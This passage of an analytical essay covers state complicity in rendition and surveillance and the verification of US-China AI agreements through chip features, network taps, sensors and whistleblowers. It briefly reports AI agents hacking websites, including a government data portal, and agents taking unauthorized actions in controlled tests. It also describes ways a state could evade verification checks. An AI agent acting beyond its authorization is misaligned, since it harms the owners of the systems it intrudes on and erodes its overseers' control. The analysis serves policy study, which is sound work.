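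The European Court of Human Rights held Macedonia responsible for Khaled el-Masri's torture both on its own territory and after the handover, according to the Council of Europe's *ECHR rendition judgment* (2012). A CIA team had beaten and stripped him at Skopje airport, and the court held Macedonia liable because its officials had let foreign agents do this on its soil. The court followed its Soering judgment in holding Macedonia responsible for his torture in Afghanistan, since Macedonian officials should have known what he might face there. Nollkaemper's *The ECtHR Finds Macedonia Responsible in Connection with Torture by the CIA* places the judgment in a line of cases that hold one state responsible in connection with another's wrongful acts.

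In July 2014, the court also ruled against Poland, where the CIA had secretly held Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Ambos notes in *The European Court of Human Rights and extraordinary renditions* that these judgments give many more details of the host state's involvement. Poland withheld evidence, and the judges drew inferences from its refusal. They concluded that Polish officials had known what the CIA was doing and had helped.

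None of these rulings stopped a detention. The CIA had left its Polish site in 2003, and in 2009 President Obama had ordered it to close its remaining prisons. The damages were also small. *The Strategic Costs of Torture* (Johnson, Mora and Schmidt, 2016) puts them at 60,000 euros for el-Masri and 130,000 for Abu Zubaydah. The court told Poland to seek assurances that the United States would not execute al-Nashiri, but it could not make the United States give them. The rulings mainly affect the next government that the United States asks for such help, which now knows that victims who cannot sue in American courts can sue the host country.

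### Surveillance and European data

EU law lets companies send personal data to countries that protect it adequately. In 2000, the European Commission decided that American companies met this standard if they followed a set of principles called Safe Harbor. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could read it.

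The Court of Justice of the European Union, which is separate from the human rights court, struck down the Commission's decision in October 2015 (Schrems I). It held that protection is adequate only if it is essentially equivalent to Europe's. A law that gives officials general access to the content of people's messages could not meet that standard, nor could a system that gives people no legal remedy.

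More than 4,000 companies had relied on Safe Harbor. Many switched to standard contract clauses that the Commission had approved, and in 2016 the Commission accepted a replacement called Privacy Shield. In July 2020, the court struck down Privacy Shield too (Schrems II). It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the new official who handled Europeans' complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies. The court upheld the standard clauses, but companies now had to check whether the destination's law allowed them to comply with the clauses, and regulators had to stop transfers where it did not.

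Most data transfers continued anyway. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop sending European users' data to the United States. Before Meta had to comply, the Commission approved a third arrangement, based on a US executive order that set new limits on surveillance and gave Europeans a way to complain. The rulings seem to have done more to change American rules than to stop transfers, probably because American companies had so much to lose.

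Neither ruling stopped European intelligence services from sharing data with the NSA. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and these cases were about companies.

### When sharing intelligence becomes complicity

A government can also help an abuser by sending it information. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another break international law if the same duty binds both and the helper knows the circumstances. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* applies this rule to American strikes on suspected drug boats. Suppose an ally tells the United States where a boat is, and American forces use that information to kill the crew unlawfully. The ally has the same duty not to kill people arbitrarily, and its tip contributed to the deaths.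 After 20 such strikes and an announcement of more, the ally could not plausibly claim ignorance. The essay suggests that knowingly taking the risk that the information will be used this way may be enough under human rights law, but notes that this is unsettled.

Britain has related written instructions for its own officials, known as the Fulford Principles. In a parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Caribbean* (2025), Lord Beamish, who chairs Parliament's intelligence committee, explained that Britain withholds intelligence when someone is likely to be tortured or killed outside the law. The principles came out of a 2019 review that followed the committee's 2018 report on detention and rendition. Their full title refers to intelligence about detainees, so it isn't obvious that they cover the crew of a boat that nobody plans to detain. Beamish raised them in a debate about such crews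 but would not comment on the case.

British courts have been reluctant to enforce limits of this kind. Noor Khan, whose father had died in an American drone strike in Pakistan, asked them to rule whether British officials could lawfully supply intelligence for such strikes. They refused, and in 2014 the Court of Appeal agreed that answering would require them to judge American conduct. In practice, therefore, the British rule depends mainly on officials following it, with an independent commissioner reviewing their compliance. In July 2025, Germany's constitutional court also rejected a complaint, brought by Yemenis, about the American base at Ramstein, which helps relay drone signals. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad but did not find a serious enough risk of systematic violations.

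The United States similarly restricts its own help through the Leahy laws, which bar training and equipment for foreign security units if there is credible information that they committed gross violations of human rights.

### What torture cost the United States among its allies

Johnson, Mora and Schmidt argued that American torture after 2001 badly damaged national security, partly because it made allies less willing to cooperate. Alberto Mora had been the US Navy's general counsel, and Averell Schmidt later wrote the study of treaty withdrawal discussed earlier.

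Several of their examples involve legal obstacles. The British army released a captured fighter in Basra in 2005 because it had nowhere suitable to hold him and did not trust American or Iraqi forces to treat him humanely. Helping torturers is a crime under British law. Finland's parliament delayed a US-EU treaty on extradition and legal cooperation from late 2005 until 2007 because it feared the treaty would breach the Finnish constitution. Spain's Supreme Court annulled a convicted terrorist's six-year sentence because some of the evidence came from his detention at Guantánamo.

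Dutch army leaders wanted to send troops to Afghanistan, but politicians feared a public backlash if those troops helped to capture people who ended up at Guantánamo. Parliament approved the deployment in early 2006, after the United States gave further assurances about the treatment of prisoners.

Ireland had to decide whether to believe an American promise it could not check. According to a leaked 2004 cable, Prime Minister Bertie Ahern had told parliament that no prisoners were passing through Shannon Airport, and he asked two visiting American senators whether he was "all right on this". Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that prisoners had passed through the airport, although some planes that stopped there later picked up prisoners elsewhere.

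In 2008, Britain's foreign secretary told Parliament that two American flights carrying prisoners had landed on the British island of Diego Garcia in 2002, despite earlier assurances to Britain that none had. Johnson and colleagues report that in 2008 Britain began requiring the US embassy to request permission before military planes landed in the United Kingdom. This gave British officials more information but did not let them see inside the planes.

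Much of the evidence comes from diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. The cables are good evidence of what foreign officials told American diplomats, but some officials may have cited torture because it was easier than admitting that they opposed the Iraq war. Two of the examples depend on Mora's memory. One of these is a warning from Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand military lawyers that cooperation would continue to decline. Mora had opposed the interrogation policy inside the Pentagon, so he was well placed to hear such complaints but also had reason to emphasize them.

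The article also collects cases in which cooperation suffered, but it does not count the requests that allies granted. It reports that 54 governments helped the CIA kidnap, transfer or torture suspects. The Dutch eventually sent their troops, and Finland ratified the treaty. The evidence shows fairly convincingly that torture caused delays and extra conditions, but not that it caused a large overall fall in cooperation.

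Courts can also strain an alliance by ordering the disclosure of an ally's alleged abuses. In 2010, British judges ordered the government to publish classified details of how the United States had treated Binyam Mohamed, a British resident, although Washington had warned that it might share less intelligence as a result. To reassure the United States, Parliament passed a law in 2013 that allows more secret hearings and prevents courts from ordering this kind of disclosure.

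### The intelligence limits of 2025

The United States began striking suspected drug boats in September 2025. By mid-December, Human Rights Watch had counted 26 strikes and 95 deaths. The Trump administration claimed that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the crews were combatants. According to Just Security's essay, however, trafficking is not armed violence, and the groups did not appear to have organized armed forces. Human rights law would then apply, which allows lethal force only as a last resort. The Coast Guard could often have stopped the boats and arrested the crews.

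Britain had long supplied intelligence for that purpose through a task force in Florida. On November 11, 2025, Bertrand reported for CNN, in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns*, that Britain had stopped more than a month earlier. Her unnamed sources said British officials considered the strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. They also said Canada would keep working with the Coast Guard but had told Washington not to use Canadian intelligence to target boats for deadly strikes.

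Canada's condition requires more trust than Britain's reported pause because Canada cannot easily see what happens to a tip after sharing it. Just Security doubted that even formal assurances would reduce the legal risk enough.

US Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied CNN's report that Britain had paused some intelligence sharing. British Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper cited his denial and said that "longstanding intelligence and law enforcement frameworks" were continuing, according to K24 Digital's *UK denies stopping intelligence sharing on drug traffickers with US*. In Hansard's *Thursday 11th December 2025* (2025), Home Office minister Lord Hanson repeated her wording and told the Lords that both foreign ministers had dismissed the reports. But those frameworks could continue while Britain withheld intelligence about boats. Britain probably did pause some sharing, since CNN's account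 was specific and British ministers never directly said that this intelligence was still being shared.

British ministers also avoided the legal question. One told the Lords that the strikes were "a matter for the United States", according to Westminster Brief's *Caribbean US Military Action*. A government cannot apply a rule against assisting unlawful killings without deciding whether the killings are unlawful, so if officials followed the rule, they must have reached some view in private.

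Colombia acted more openly and reversed itself sooner. On November 11, President Gustavo Petro ordered Colombian security forces to suspend intelligence sharing with American agencies as long as the strikes continued. Within days, his ministers said cooperation would go on. Petro cited human rights, but he was also in a bitter dispute with Trump, whose government had imposed sanctions on him in October.

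The Dutch limits had a broader cause than the boat strikes. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, described the limits in a letter to the US director of national intelligence. In October, the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services had said they were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. "Sometimes we don't share things anymore," the military chief said. His civilian counterpart mentioned the politicization of intelligence and human rights violations. Their quoted remarks did not refer to the boat strikes.

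Britain continued to work closely with American forces despite what it withheld. Milligan and Wickham (2026) reported in *UK sees Russia tanker seizure as show of Europe's role* that Britain gave surveillance and naval support when the United States seized a Russian-flagged tanker in January 2026. In February 2026, a member of the Lords said that the Royal Navy's ship in the Caribbean was fully linked to the intelligence picture supplied by both countries, according to Westminster Brief's *Royal Navy Caribbean*.

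During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Britain agreed to help the United States only with limited defensive action against missile sites used to attack countries in the region. 10 Downing Street's *Summary of the UK Government legal position* said this did not signal wider British involvement. Like Canada with its intelligence, Britain was trying to limit what its help could be used for.

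In August 2026, the Ministry of Defence confirmed that Royal Navy personnel had served on American ships in the Caribbean during the period of the strikes. Action on Armed Violence's *UK military personnel served on US warships in Caribbean during strikes* says the ministry would not name the ships or describe their roles, and that its answer does not establish British involvement in any attack. Britain never publicly confirmed the pause in intelligence sharing, so it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

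### What carries over to verification

The rules on complicity apply only when help contributes to an abuse. Letting foreign officers count the warheads on a missile does not normally help anyone torture or kill, so a court would have little reason to forbid it. But if a European government gave inspectors a list of weapons scientists, knowing that the inspectors' state had killed such people elsewhere, it might face the same legal objection as an ally that passed on the location of a boat.

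Allies also share intelligence voluntarily. Britain could stop sending reports about boats without notice and without breaking a treaty, whereas a party to an arms agreement that suddenly shuts out inspectors will usually be in breach. The allied cases are therefore probably better evidence of whether a state would sign an inspection agreement than of whether it would keep admitting inspectors afterwards.

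China and Russia have no independent courts that could force them to refuse cooperation. China has never been under a regional human rights court. Russia was under the European Court of Human Rights until 2022, but a 2015 law had already let Russia's constitutional court declare the European court's rulings unenforceable. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Beijing can cite this law when it wants to refuse, but the law does not prevent it from agreeing, because officials can grant the approval. An American rights violation would affect either government's decision only by changing its judgment of its own interests or of how American inspectors would behave.

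Rights violations could still affect an agreement between rivals indirectly, if they lead allies to withhold help that a state needs to monitor the other side. In early 1979, the Iranian revolution closed two American listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests, and opponents of SALT II used the loss to argue that the United States could not verify the treaty. In the worked example, the treaty was worth 0.2 to a state that caught 90 percent of cheating. If losing an ally's stations reduced that to 80 percent, the treaty would be worth nothing to the state, even if its rival was as trustworthy as before.

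The law on complicity is unlikely to cause such a loss, because data from a missile test do not help anyone kill a boat's crew. Distrust could cause it. The closest example is the Dutch limits, which reportedly covered intelligence on Russia, but the Dutch services did not say how much they were withholding or whether any of it concerned Russian weapons.

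## Verification of AI agreements between the United States and China

An ally's listening post can detect a missile test, but a satellite photograph of a data center shows almost nothing about the programs running inside. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues therefore conclude that outside observation is of limited use for checking compliance with AI rules, and that a state would need its rival's cooperation. Inspectors would depend on equipment and employees inside the rival's most valuable companies. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have announced nothing that provides for such access.

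### A hotline and an unwritten understanding

The U.S.-China talks on AI grew out of a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The two met again in Washington in September and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement. Both are closer to the advance notice of military exercises in the Helsinki Final Act than to the INF Treaty.

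A hotline still depends on credibility. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online on their own, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

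Telling Chinese officials that an intrusion was accidental would do little to change their minds without supporting evidence. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was deliberate, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A guilty government would make that claim perhaps 90 percent of the time and an innocent one always would, so the call should lower their estimate only to 28 percent. Suppose Washington also hands over the activity records of the AI agents involved. If a guilty government could fake convincing records 20 percent of the time, and an innocent one could produce them 90 percent of the time, the estimate falls to about 8 percent.

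An honest government might also have nothing to report because it lacks information about its own AI companies. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, explains that no US federal law requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents, though some states have passed such laws. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack the technical skill to assess advanced models.

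The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether China accepted a military limit or only a general principle. Washington's position was also unclear, since the Pentagon had quarreled with the AI developer Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's refusal to support fully autonomous weapons.

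The understanding would be hard to check even if it were put in writing. An inspector might confirm that a drone's software requires human approval before firing, but the owner could remove that requirement with an update the next day. Harack and colleagues expected rules on AI-enabled weapons to be only partly verifiable even after five years of serious work.

### What an agreement might limit

Most proposals concern the development of advanced models in data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would verify compliance by tracking AI chips. Less drastic rules might require developers to test each model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to stop work on a model whose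 risks they could not manage.

To verify a cap on training, inspectors can estimate the size of a training run partly from the number of chips and the electricity they use, much as they can count missile silos from above. Testing a model for its ability to help build biological weapons requires running the model, which is the developer's most valuable secret. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, rivals should accept a cap on training more readily than a rule on testing, because the cap reveals less that an inspector could exploit.

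Baker and colleagues worked out what inspectors would have to establish for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They would need to know that

- developers had described their declared work accurately,
- the declared work met the rules,
- nobody was doing undeclared work in known data centers, and
- nobody had a hidden data center.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these violations was hardest to detect. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching any of the first three kinds of violation but only a 30 percent chance of finding a hidden data center, the agreement's effective detection rate would be about 30 percent.

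No such system exists yet. Harack and colleagues thought that states could already verify some agreements, such as those to pool resources for a shared project, but could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute. They believed this could change within a few years if governments made a serious effort, even assuming that developers could spread training over many small sites and that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. But their forecast depends on equipment that nobody has built and tested at the necessary scale.

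### Six ways to check

In a working paper led by the American research organization RAND, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, each of which requires the parties to believe something different about each other.

| Method | How it works | What the parties must believe | Practice that would damage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The chip keeps a signed record of what it ran | The supplier did not rig the chip | Putting back doors in exported equipment |
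| Network taps | A device samples the data passing between chips | The inspectors will not steal models or sabotage the system | Hiding interception equipment in inspection devices |
| Physical sensors | Meters record power use, heat or other signals | The host has not tampered with the meters or hidden other power supplies | Secretly concealing weapons work from inspectors |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations privately | The host will not punish them | Jailing or silencing people who report wrongdoing |
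| Interviews | Inspectors question employees on agreed subjects | The host will not coach or threaten employees, and inspectors will not recruit them as spies | Intimidating witnesses, or using civilian work as cover for spying |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and interception | Accusations based on secret evidence are honest | Making false or selective accusations |

The first two methods depend more on a state's credibility as a supplier or inspector than whistleblower programs do. Whistleblower programs depend mostly on how the inspected state treats its own people, which is the subject of Sakharov's original argument.

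### Equipment in the data center

Chip security features could give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of every model the chip trains. Another feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a model without seeing it and without revealing the test questions to its owner, who therefore could not prepare for them.

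But the same features require trust in whoever designed the chip. China would have to trust Nvidia's chips despite its complaint about the H20, and the United States would have to trust chips from Huawei, the Chinese company that has worked on its own version of Confidential Computing. Even an honest supplier might sell a chip that others could break into. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing technologies in 2024. If both sides decided that existing chips were too insecure, Baker and colleagues calculated that replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

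Some designers would go further and build chips that block forbidden programs. This would enforce the agreement as well as verify it, but it would also let someone disable a rival's AI industry. One proposed safeguard would require several parties to approve any shutdown. It would be hard to persuade a state that feared hidden kill switches in ordinary chips to accept chips openly built with one.

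Network taps avoid the problem of trusting the chip, because both sides could design and inspect the tap separately. But they create a more obvious spying risk, because the data passing between chips may contain the model. Baker and colleagues suggest physically limiting how much information can leave the site. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. If the equipment could release only 1,000 bits a day, stealing the model through it would take about 22 million years, even if the inspectors were dishonest.

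That limit would not protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key could leave the same data center in about six hours. The host would therefore want to check each message's contents as well as its length, and it would still need to place some trust in the inspectors for any part it could not interpret.

Physical sensors reveal less, so they are safer for the host but less precise. A power meter can show that chips are using more power than the declared program requires, but not what they are computing. In a data center with 100,000 chips, a 5 percent error could conceal the use of 5,000, which is enough for a large project by Baker and colleagues' definition. The host could also run a hidden power cable or an unmetered generator. Sensors are therefore most useful when inspectors can visit to check for these.

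Some of the analysis could take place in a small data center that both sides guarded. The inspecting state would supply and operate the computers, and the host would control everything that left the building. Neither side would then have to rely entirely on the other's honesty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that some methods need the monitored state's participation, but that they should make it hard to lie undetected.

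### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews need no new technology. Inspectors could ask engineers separately what they had worked on and compare their answers with the company's declaration. Employees might rehearse their answers, especially if they feared their government. Better lie detectors might help, but because of the potential for abuse, Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them. A government could, for example, also use them on dissidents.

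Baker and colleagues treat interviews and whistleblower programs as separate checks, but fear of the security services could undermine both. If each method independently had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 75 percent chance. If threats silenced the same people in both settings, the second method would add little to the first.

Intelligence services could look for violations without the other side's permission. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's cheating, since each would want to catch the other. But each would also have a motive to exaggerate. After the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003, a third country would have good reason to ask for evidence it could examine.

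Spying also interferes with the other verification methods. A state that broke into a rival's AI company to check for a forbidden training run could also copy the company's models. The break-in would raise d, the state's chance of detecting a violation. But if the victim discovered it, it would also raise m, the chance the victim assigns to inspectors misusing their access. The victim might then refuse network taps, which could have provided the same check without a break-in.

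### Whistleblowers in the two countries

A secret AI project may need many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the data centers. If each of them had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. Fear of punishment would lower that figure. Automation could also lower it by reducing the number of people needed. With only 30 people, the chance of at least one report would be 26 percent.

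Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower program that would work even where the state watches people's phones and computers. Employers would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the visit. Employees could read their company's declarations on a supervised computer and tell the inspectors privately if anything was false. The two governments would agree in advance on which questions inspectors could ask. The program might also offer whistleblowers rewards or asylum.

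American law gives limited protection to whistleblowers who could help verify an AI agreement. A California law passed in 2025 protects employees who manage safety risks at frontier AI developers and report serious dangers to their managers or to state or federal authorities. The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. IFP, an American think tank, has asked Congress to pass whistleblower protections as part of a wider law on companies that use AI to automate AI research. Companies can also pressure employees privately. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements under which they could have lost valuable shares for criticizing the company.

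None of this gives an American engineer a right to speak to Chinese inspectors. Someone who passed a company's trade secrets to a foreign government could be prosecuted for economic espionage. The legal risk would be greater on a classified project, because American courts do not accept the public interest as a defense for disclosing national defense secrets. American protection is therefore weakest for people in military and intelligence programs, where a government could most easily hide a forbidden training run.

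Chinese regulators also encourage some kinds of reporting by paying people who expose serious violations of market rules, such as those on food safety. But these reports go to the government, and an engineer who reported a violation that the government had ordered would need protection from the government itself. Since 2023, China's counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security and interests, even if they are not classified. The law is broad enough to cover almost anything an engineer might tell a foreign inspector about an advanced AI project.

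The case of Li Wenliang illustrates the risk to whistleblowers. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li, a doctor, for warning colleagues about a new illness. He died of COVID-19 the next month, and after a public outcry an official inquiry found that the reprimand had been improper. Warning other doctors about a danger to their patients is far less provocative than telling a foreign government about a secret program.

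An American employee would probably face less risk overall than a Chinese one, because journalists, independent courts and members of Congress might help. Beijing would therefore probably learn more about American companies from the same treaty clause than Washington would learn about Chinese ones. This could make American negotiators reluctant to rely on the method and Chinese negotiators happy to accept it.

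Both countries would have to change their laws for the program to work. The legal right to report treaty violations that Rotblat proposed long ago would protect engineers in either country from prosecution for agreed disclosures. Inspectors could partly check whether the right was respected by seeing whether the expected employees kept their appointments and whether those who did still had their jobs a year later. An employer might send impostors, but inspectors could test visitors' knowledge and compare their names with published research.

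### Why Washington distrusts Beijing

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that the United States neither trusted China nor had the means to verify what it did. If Harack and colleagues are right, several years of engineering could supply much of the means. Until then, the lack of trust matters more than it would in a missile treaty, because officials have less hard evidence that could outweigh their initial suspicions.

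The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, argues that China would cheat, which implies a low q, the probability that China would comply. Better detection could partly make up for a low q. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, points to Chinese repression. Its argument is strongest when made about detection, as Sakharov made it. As a prediction that a repressive government will break its agreements, it faces the same objections as Reagan's claim about the Soviet Union.

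American officials also accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes those accusations as part of the background to the September talks. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, American authorities have accepted and repeated the AI industry's reports of theft, and the State Department has told embassies to warn other countries about Chinese models. If the accusations are true, they bear directly on whether Chinese inspectors would use a network tap honestly. They have little to do with how China treats dissidents, and they would give an American company reason to refuse access even if China became a democracy.

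### Why Beijing distrusts Washington

Chinese officials' recent complaints are mostly about chips. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced new limits on exports of advanced AI chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the limits were meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through foreign data centers, and that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips and export controls among the main disputes that remained after the friendly meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improvement in relations.

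Export controls suggest that Washington wants to keep China behind in AI. A Chinese official could reasonably infer that American inspectors would have a strong motive to exploit whatever they saw in a Chinese data center. The controls therefore raise the official's estimate of m, much as a record of unlawful spying would. But because they are open and, under American law, legal, they are evidence only of motive, not of past misconduct or skill at deception.

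Chinese scholars have raised two further concerns. According to an article from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two Trump administration documents place AI safety firmly within national security. An agency with that outlook may see an inspection partly as a chance to learn about a competitor. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) begins with a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unauthorized actions during controlled tests. This example concerns whether American companies can control their own products. A developer might sincerely promise restraint and still break an agreement because its agents acted in ways it did not intend.

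None of these complaints is about American rights violations, though Chinese officials do discuss such violations elsewhere. The Chinese government publishes an annual report on human rights in the United States, and its spokespeople have often brought up Snowden's disclosures when Washington accuses China of hacking. The suspicion of back doors in the H20 also shows that secret American surveillance can matter in discussions of equipment. But Beijing treated that surveillance as a threat to Chinese security, with little concern for whether it broke American law or violated anyone's rights.

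On this evidence, China's main stated reasons for distrust are export controls and rivalry. Guantánamo or the treatment of prisoners in the United States would probably make little difference to a Chinese decision on inspections, while the discovery of a new back door in an American chip could make a large difference. However, the evidence consists of only a few public statements, which may omit some of the Chinese negotiators' concerns. Beijing has a reason to keep human rights out of AI talks, since Washington could easily respond by criticizing China's record.

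Chinese leaders have expressed interest in cooperation despite distrust. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi as calling in July for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global governance framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American research institute, chose the quotations to show China's willingness to coordinate, so they are not a balanced sample. They also don't show whether China would let foreigners into its data centers. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, likewise presents AI safety as an area where cooperation still matters.

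### Research before an agreement

Researchers from China, the United States and Europe have started working on verification together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, on November 24, five days after the Shenzhen meeting. They look for lessons in past cooperation and discuss how to turn broad goals for AI into claims that can be checked. They describe three complementary approaches to checking these claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They acknowledge that some of the methods are much less mature than others and that governments and companies would have to help test them.

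Joint research deals with one cause of distrust before it can harm an agreement. Chinese and American engineers could design a network tap together, as Britain and Norway did with their warhead detector. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges verification well suited to cooperation between rivals. The engineers can test a prototype on a small model of no commercial value, so they need not reveal their countries' best work.

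Little funding is available so far. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. They recommend running pilot programs, then having expert hackers try to defeat the equipment before it is mass-produced. Governments that start this work during a crisis would have to either use equipment that had not been properly tested against attack or accept a long delay.

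Publishing research on verification is risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that such work could guide people who want to evade verification, and that governments could misuse the tools. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details so that everyone can look for flaws, and keeping others secret so that cheaters cannot prepare for every test. But a host country can hardly be sure that a secret test is harmless, especially if the test comes from a country that has hidden things in equipment before.

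Formal limits on AI are probably some way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the press before the Shenzhen meeting that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Carnegie Endowment (2026) published a more modest proposal, under which the two countries would improve AI safety separately but in parallel, without needing inspectors. Each would still have to decide how much of the other's announced progress to believe, based only on what the other chose to publish, what its own intelligence services found, and what the other's laws allowed employees and journalists to reveal.

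## How a government can bind itself in law

Every promise of restraint that a government makes to a treaty partner is weakened by the government's power to change its own rules. An engineer in California might report a breach of an AI treaty if a law protected her, for example, but lawmakers could repeal that law the following year. Thomas Hobbes wrote of sovereigns in 1651 that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". But governments have found ways to make their promises slow or difficult to withdraw, and these might restore some of the credibility a government loses when a violation is disclosed.

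### Why it can pay to be open to a lawsuit

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. He noted that the law gives companies the right to be sued as well as the right to sue, and wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Few people would lend to a company if no court could make it repay.

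English kings could not bind themselves in this way in the 17th century. They forced subjects to lend them money and repaid it late, and in 1672 Charles II stopped paying most of what he owed the London bankers. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 largely solved the problem. Parliament gained control of taxes and set some aside to pay the interest on particular loans, and the Crown soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s.

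Later historians have questioned how much of this the new constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved mainly with wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders were safest when the Whigs, whom many of them supported, controlled Parliament. If he is right, the Crown kept its promise partly because its creditors had political power. A foreign government has no seats in Congress, so a promise to it needs some other support.

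### Six tests

A treaty partner can judge how far a promise binds its maker by asking six questions.

- Public text: can the partner read the whole rule, including its exceptions and the official interpretation of it?
- Difficulty of repeal: how many people have to agree before the rule changes, and how much warning will the partner get?
- Protection of foreigners: does the rule cover the partner's citizens as well as the state's own?
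- Outside checking: can someone whom the government does not control find out whether officials obey?
- Remedy: can a person or state harmed by a breach get a binding decision?
- Loss on breach: does the government lose something it values if it breaks the rule?

How hard a rule is to repeal matters more the longer an agreement is meant to last. Suppose one official can revoke a rule, and each year there is a 15 percent chance that the official or a successor will. The rule has about a 20 percent chance of lasting ten years. If repeal requires a legislature and the yearly chance falls to 2 percent, the rule's chance of lasting ten years rises to about 82 percent.

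Legal protections for foreigners matter most when the partner worries about inspectors. A law that stops a government from spying on its own citizens might reassure voters, but it does little to lower m, the chance that the government's inspectors will misuse their access in another country.

### The legal forms compared

The table applies the tests to the forms an American promise could take. The entries describe what each form normally provides, though a well-drafted text can do better.

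| Form | Public text | Who can undo it | Foreigners | Outside checking | Remedy | Loss on breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Usually | The office that made it | Only if it mentions them | None | None | Embarrassment |
| Executive order | Usually, but secret changes are possible | The president | Only if it covers them | Rare | Rarely in court | Embarrassment |
| Statute | Yes, but secret interpretations are possible | Congress, normally with the president | Only if it covers them | Courts and Congress | Sometimes | Penalties, if the law sets them |
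| Treaty | Usually | Congress can override it, and presidents have withdrawn alone | The partner state, and sometimes its citizens | Inspectors, if the treaty provides them | Mostly between governments | The partner may stop complying |
| Binding unilateral declaration | Yes | The state, but not arbitrarily | Other states | None | An international court, if it has jurisdiction | An adverse judgment, if a court hears the case |

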